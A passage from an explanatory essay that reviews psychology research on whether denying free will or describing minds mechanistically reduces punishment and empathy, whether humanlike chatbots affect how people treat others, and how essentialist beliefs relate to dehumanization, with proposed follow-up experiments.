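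| What the students read or studied | Average sentence | What the comparison group read or studied | Average sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a passage by Francis Crick that rejects free will | 2.91 | a passage unrelated to free will | 3.96 |
| articles about brain research | 3.10 | articles about nuclear power and headache remedies | 3.83 |
| a neuroscience course (before and after) | 3.41, then 2.91 | a geography course (before and after) | 3.32, then 3.08 |

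The articles about brain research are the most relevant to machine descriptions, because they never mentioned free will. Students who read them also blamed the man slightly less, at 5.48 out of 7 compared with 6.03. The courses provide little evidence, because although sentences fell significantly only among the neuroscience students, the difference between the two classes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

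Later research has made the effect on punishment doubtful. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow et al., 2022) combined the results of 145 experiments that tried to change belief in free will, including the two in which Shariff and colleagues used reading material. In the nine experiments that measured punishment, arguments against free will reduced it by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The effect disappeared when the researchers corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, although this correction is unreliable with so few experiments.

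Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, also found that changing people's general belief in free will did not affect their moral judgements. Those judgements depended instead on whether people thought the particular person had been able to choose. This may be why a judge could be lenient towards one offender with a brain disorder without becoming lenient towards all offenders, whose actions also come from their brains.

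The same meta-analysis gives little support to the idea that a mechanistic view makes people behave worse. Across 23 experiments on outcomes such as cheating, prejudice and unwillingness to help, arguments against free will seemed to worsen behavior by a third of a standard deviation. But the larger studies tended to find no effect, and correcting for small studies again reduced the estimate to zero.

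These experiments may also have been too weak to show what a lasting change of belief would do. The arguments lowered belief in free will by only 0.29 of a standard deviation on average, and the effect seemed to fade during the experiment. The arguments also weakened belief in dualism by about as much, so researchers could not have told which belief was responsible if behaviour had changed.

Even a reliable reduction in punishment would not seem like a benefit to everyone. Someone who thinks murderers deserve to suffer would see it as a failure to take murder seriously.

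### Whether humanlike machines make people treat each other worse

Weizenbaum warned about people who treat machines like humans, so experiments that change how people think about humans do not test his warning. The surveys by Pan and colleagues and by Jacobs and colleagues are more relevant but give it little support, since neither found that people who used AI or read its answers thought less of human minds.

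A person's opinion of human minds does not reliably predict how she treats people. Someone used to a chatbot that answers at once and never takes offence might become short with a slow receptionist, even if she is quite sure that the receptionist has feelings. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to use a humanlike or a plain chatbot for several weeks, then observe how patiently they deal with a stranger who makes mistakes.

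### Whether belief in essences protects people

Belief in a special human nature may not protect people from mistreatment, though people who make the moral objection may hope it does. *Essentially Subhuman* reports three studies that link essentialism with dehumanization. In the first, Americans who thought more in terms of essences were more likely to dehumanize people from other countries. In the second, the researchers encouraged some participants to think that human traits can change and others to think that traits are fixed. Those encouraged to think that traits can change expressed less essentialism, and this difference statistically accounted for a reduction in dehumanization. The third study had similar results when the researchers targeted beliefs about racial differences.

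These studies concern the essences that people attribute to particular groups, not an essence that all humans share. A person who thinks everyone has the same deep nature has less reason to see foreigners as subhuman. But if she thinks being human depends on something hidden, she could deny that a particular group has it.

In *Psychological Essentialism and Dehumanization*, the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner describes how, after Europeans reached the Americas, some scholars claimed that the people there had human bodies but no proper souls. Kronfeldner argues that claims about hidden essences are useful to people who want to dehumanize others because no evidence counts against them. A colonist could watch a mother comfort her child and still insist, wrongly, that she had no soul. An essentialist can dismiss a robot's apparent sympathy in the same way.

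Kronfeldner does not think that essentialism is necessary for dehumanization. Some Europeans looked down on Amerindians for supposedly not descending from Adam, which is a claim about ancestry rather than a hidden nature. In 1881 Gustave Le Bon ranked women below men without drawing a sharp line between them. He admitted that some women were far superior to the average man, but he compared them to a gorilla with two heads and dismissed them as exceptions.

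Le Bon belonged to a movement that measured skulls to look for mental differences. Most scientists who studied human differences at the time were materialists, and many treated the mind as identical to the brain or closely tied to it. So giving up belief in the soul did not stop people from dehumanizing others.

Prejudice can also come before essentialism. Kronfeldner cites research suggesting that some men who are prejudiced against gay men come to believe in a sharp boundary between gay and straight people because the belief protects their own identity. Some essentialist beliefs, such as the belief that homosexuality is fixed rather than chosen, can be associated with less prejudice. The effect of an essentialist belief therefore depends on its content and the group it concerns.

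### Whether the results apply to computation

Lebowitz and Ahn used descriptions of genes and brains, and Shariff and colleagues used brain research and Crick's argument against free will. Neither team separately tested the claim that thought is computation, so the clinicians' results are more relevant to Marta's way of describing minds than to that claim, which she rejects.

An article on the website of the radio station WWNO (2014) quotes Shariff as saying "Yes, absolutely" when asked whether something special about neuroscience produces the effects. But his team compared brain research with nuclear power and headache remedies, not with another scientific account of the mind, so their results cannot show whether a computational account would have had the same effect.

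A computational description might do less harm than a biological one. A therapist could say that a patient learned from early experiences to expect rejection and now gives friendly signals too little weight. This describes how the patient processes information, but it also includes her thoughts and life history. But a therapist who said that the patient was running faulty software might sound colder than one who mentioned brain chemistry.

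Researchers could describe the same patient to clinicians with a chemical explanation, a computational one, a life history or no explanation, and measure empathy, blame and how different the patient seems from other people. They could also tell half the clinicians that the explanation applies to every mind, including their own. If those clinicians felt as much empathy as the ones who read the life history, any loss of empathy among the others would come from setting patients apart rather than from describing them as mechanisms.
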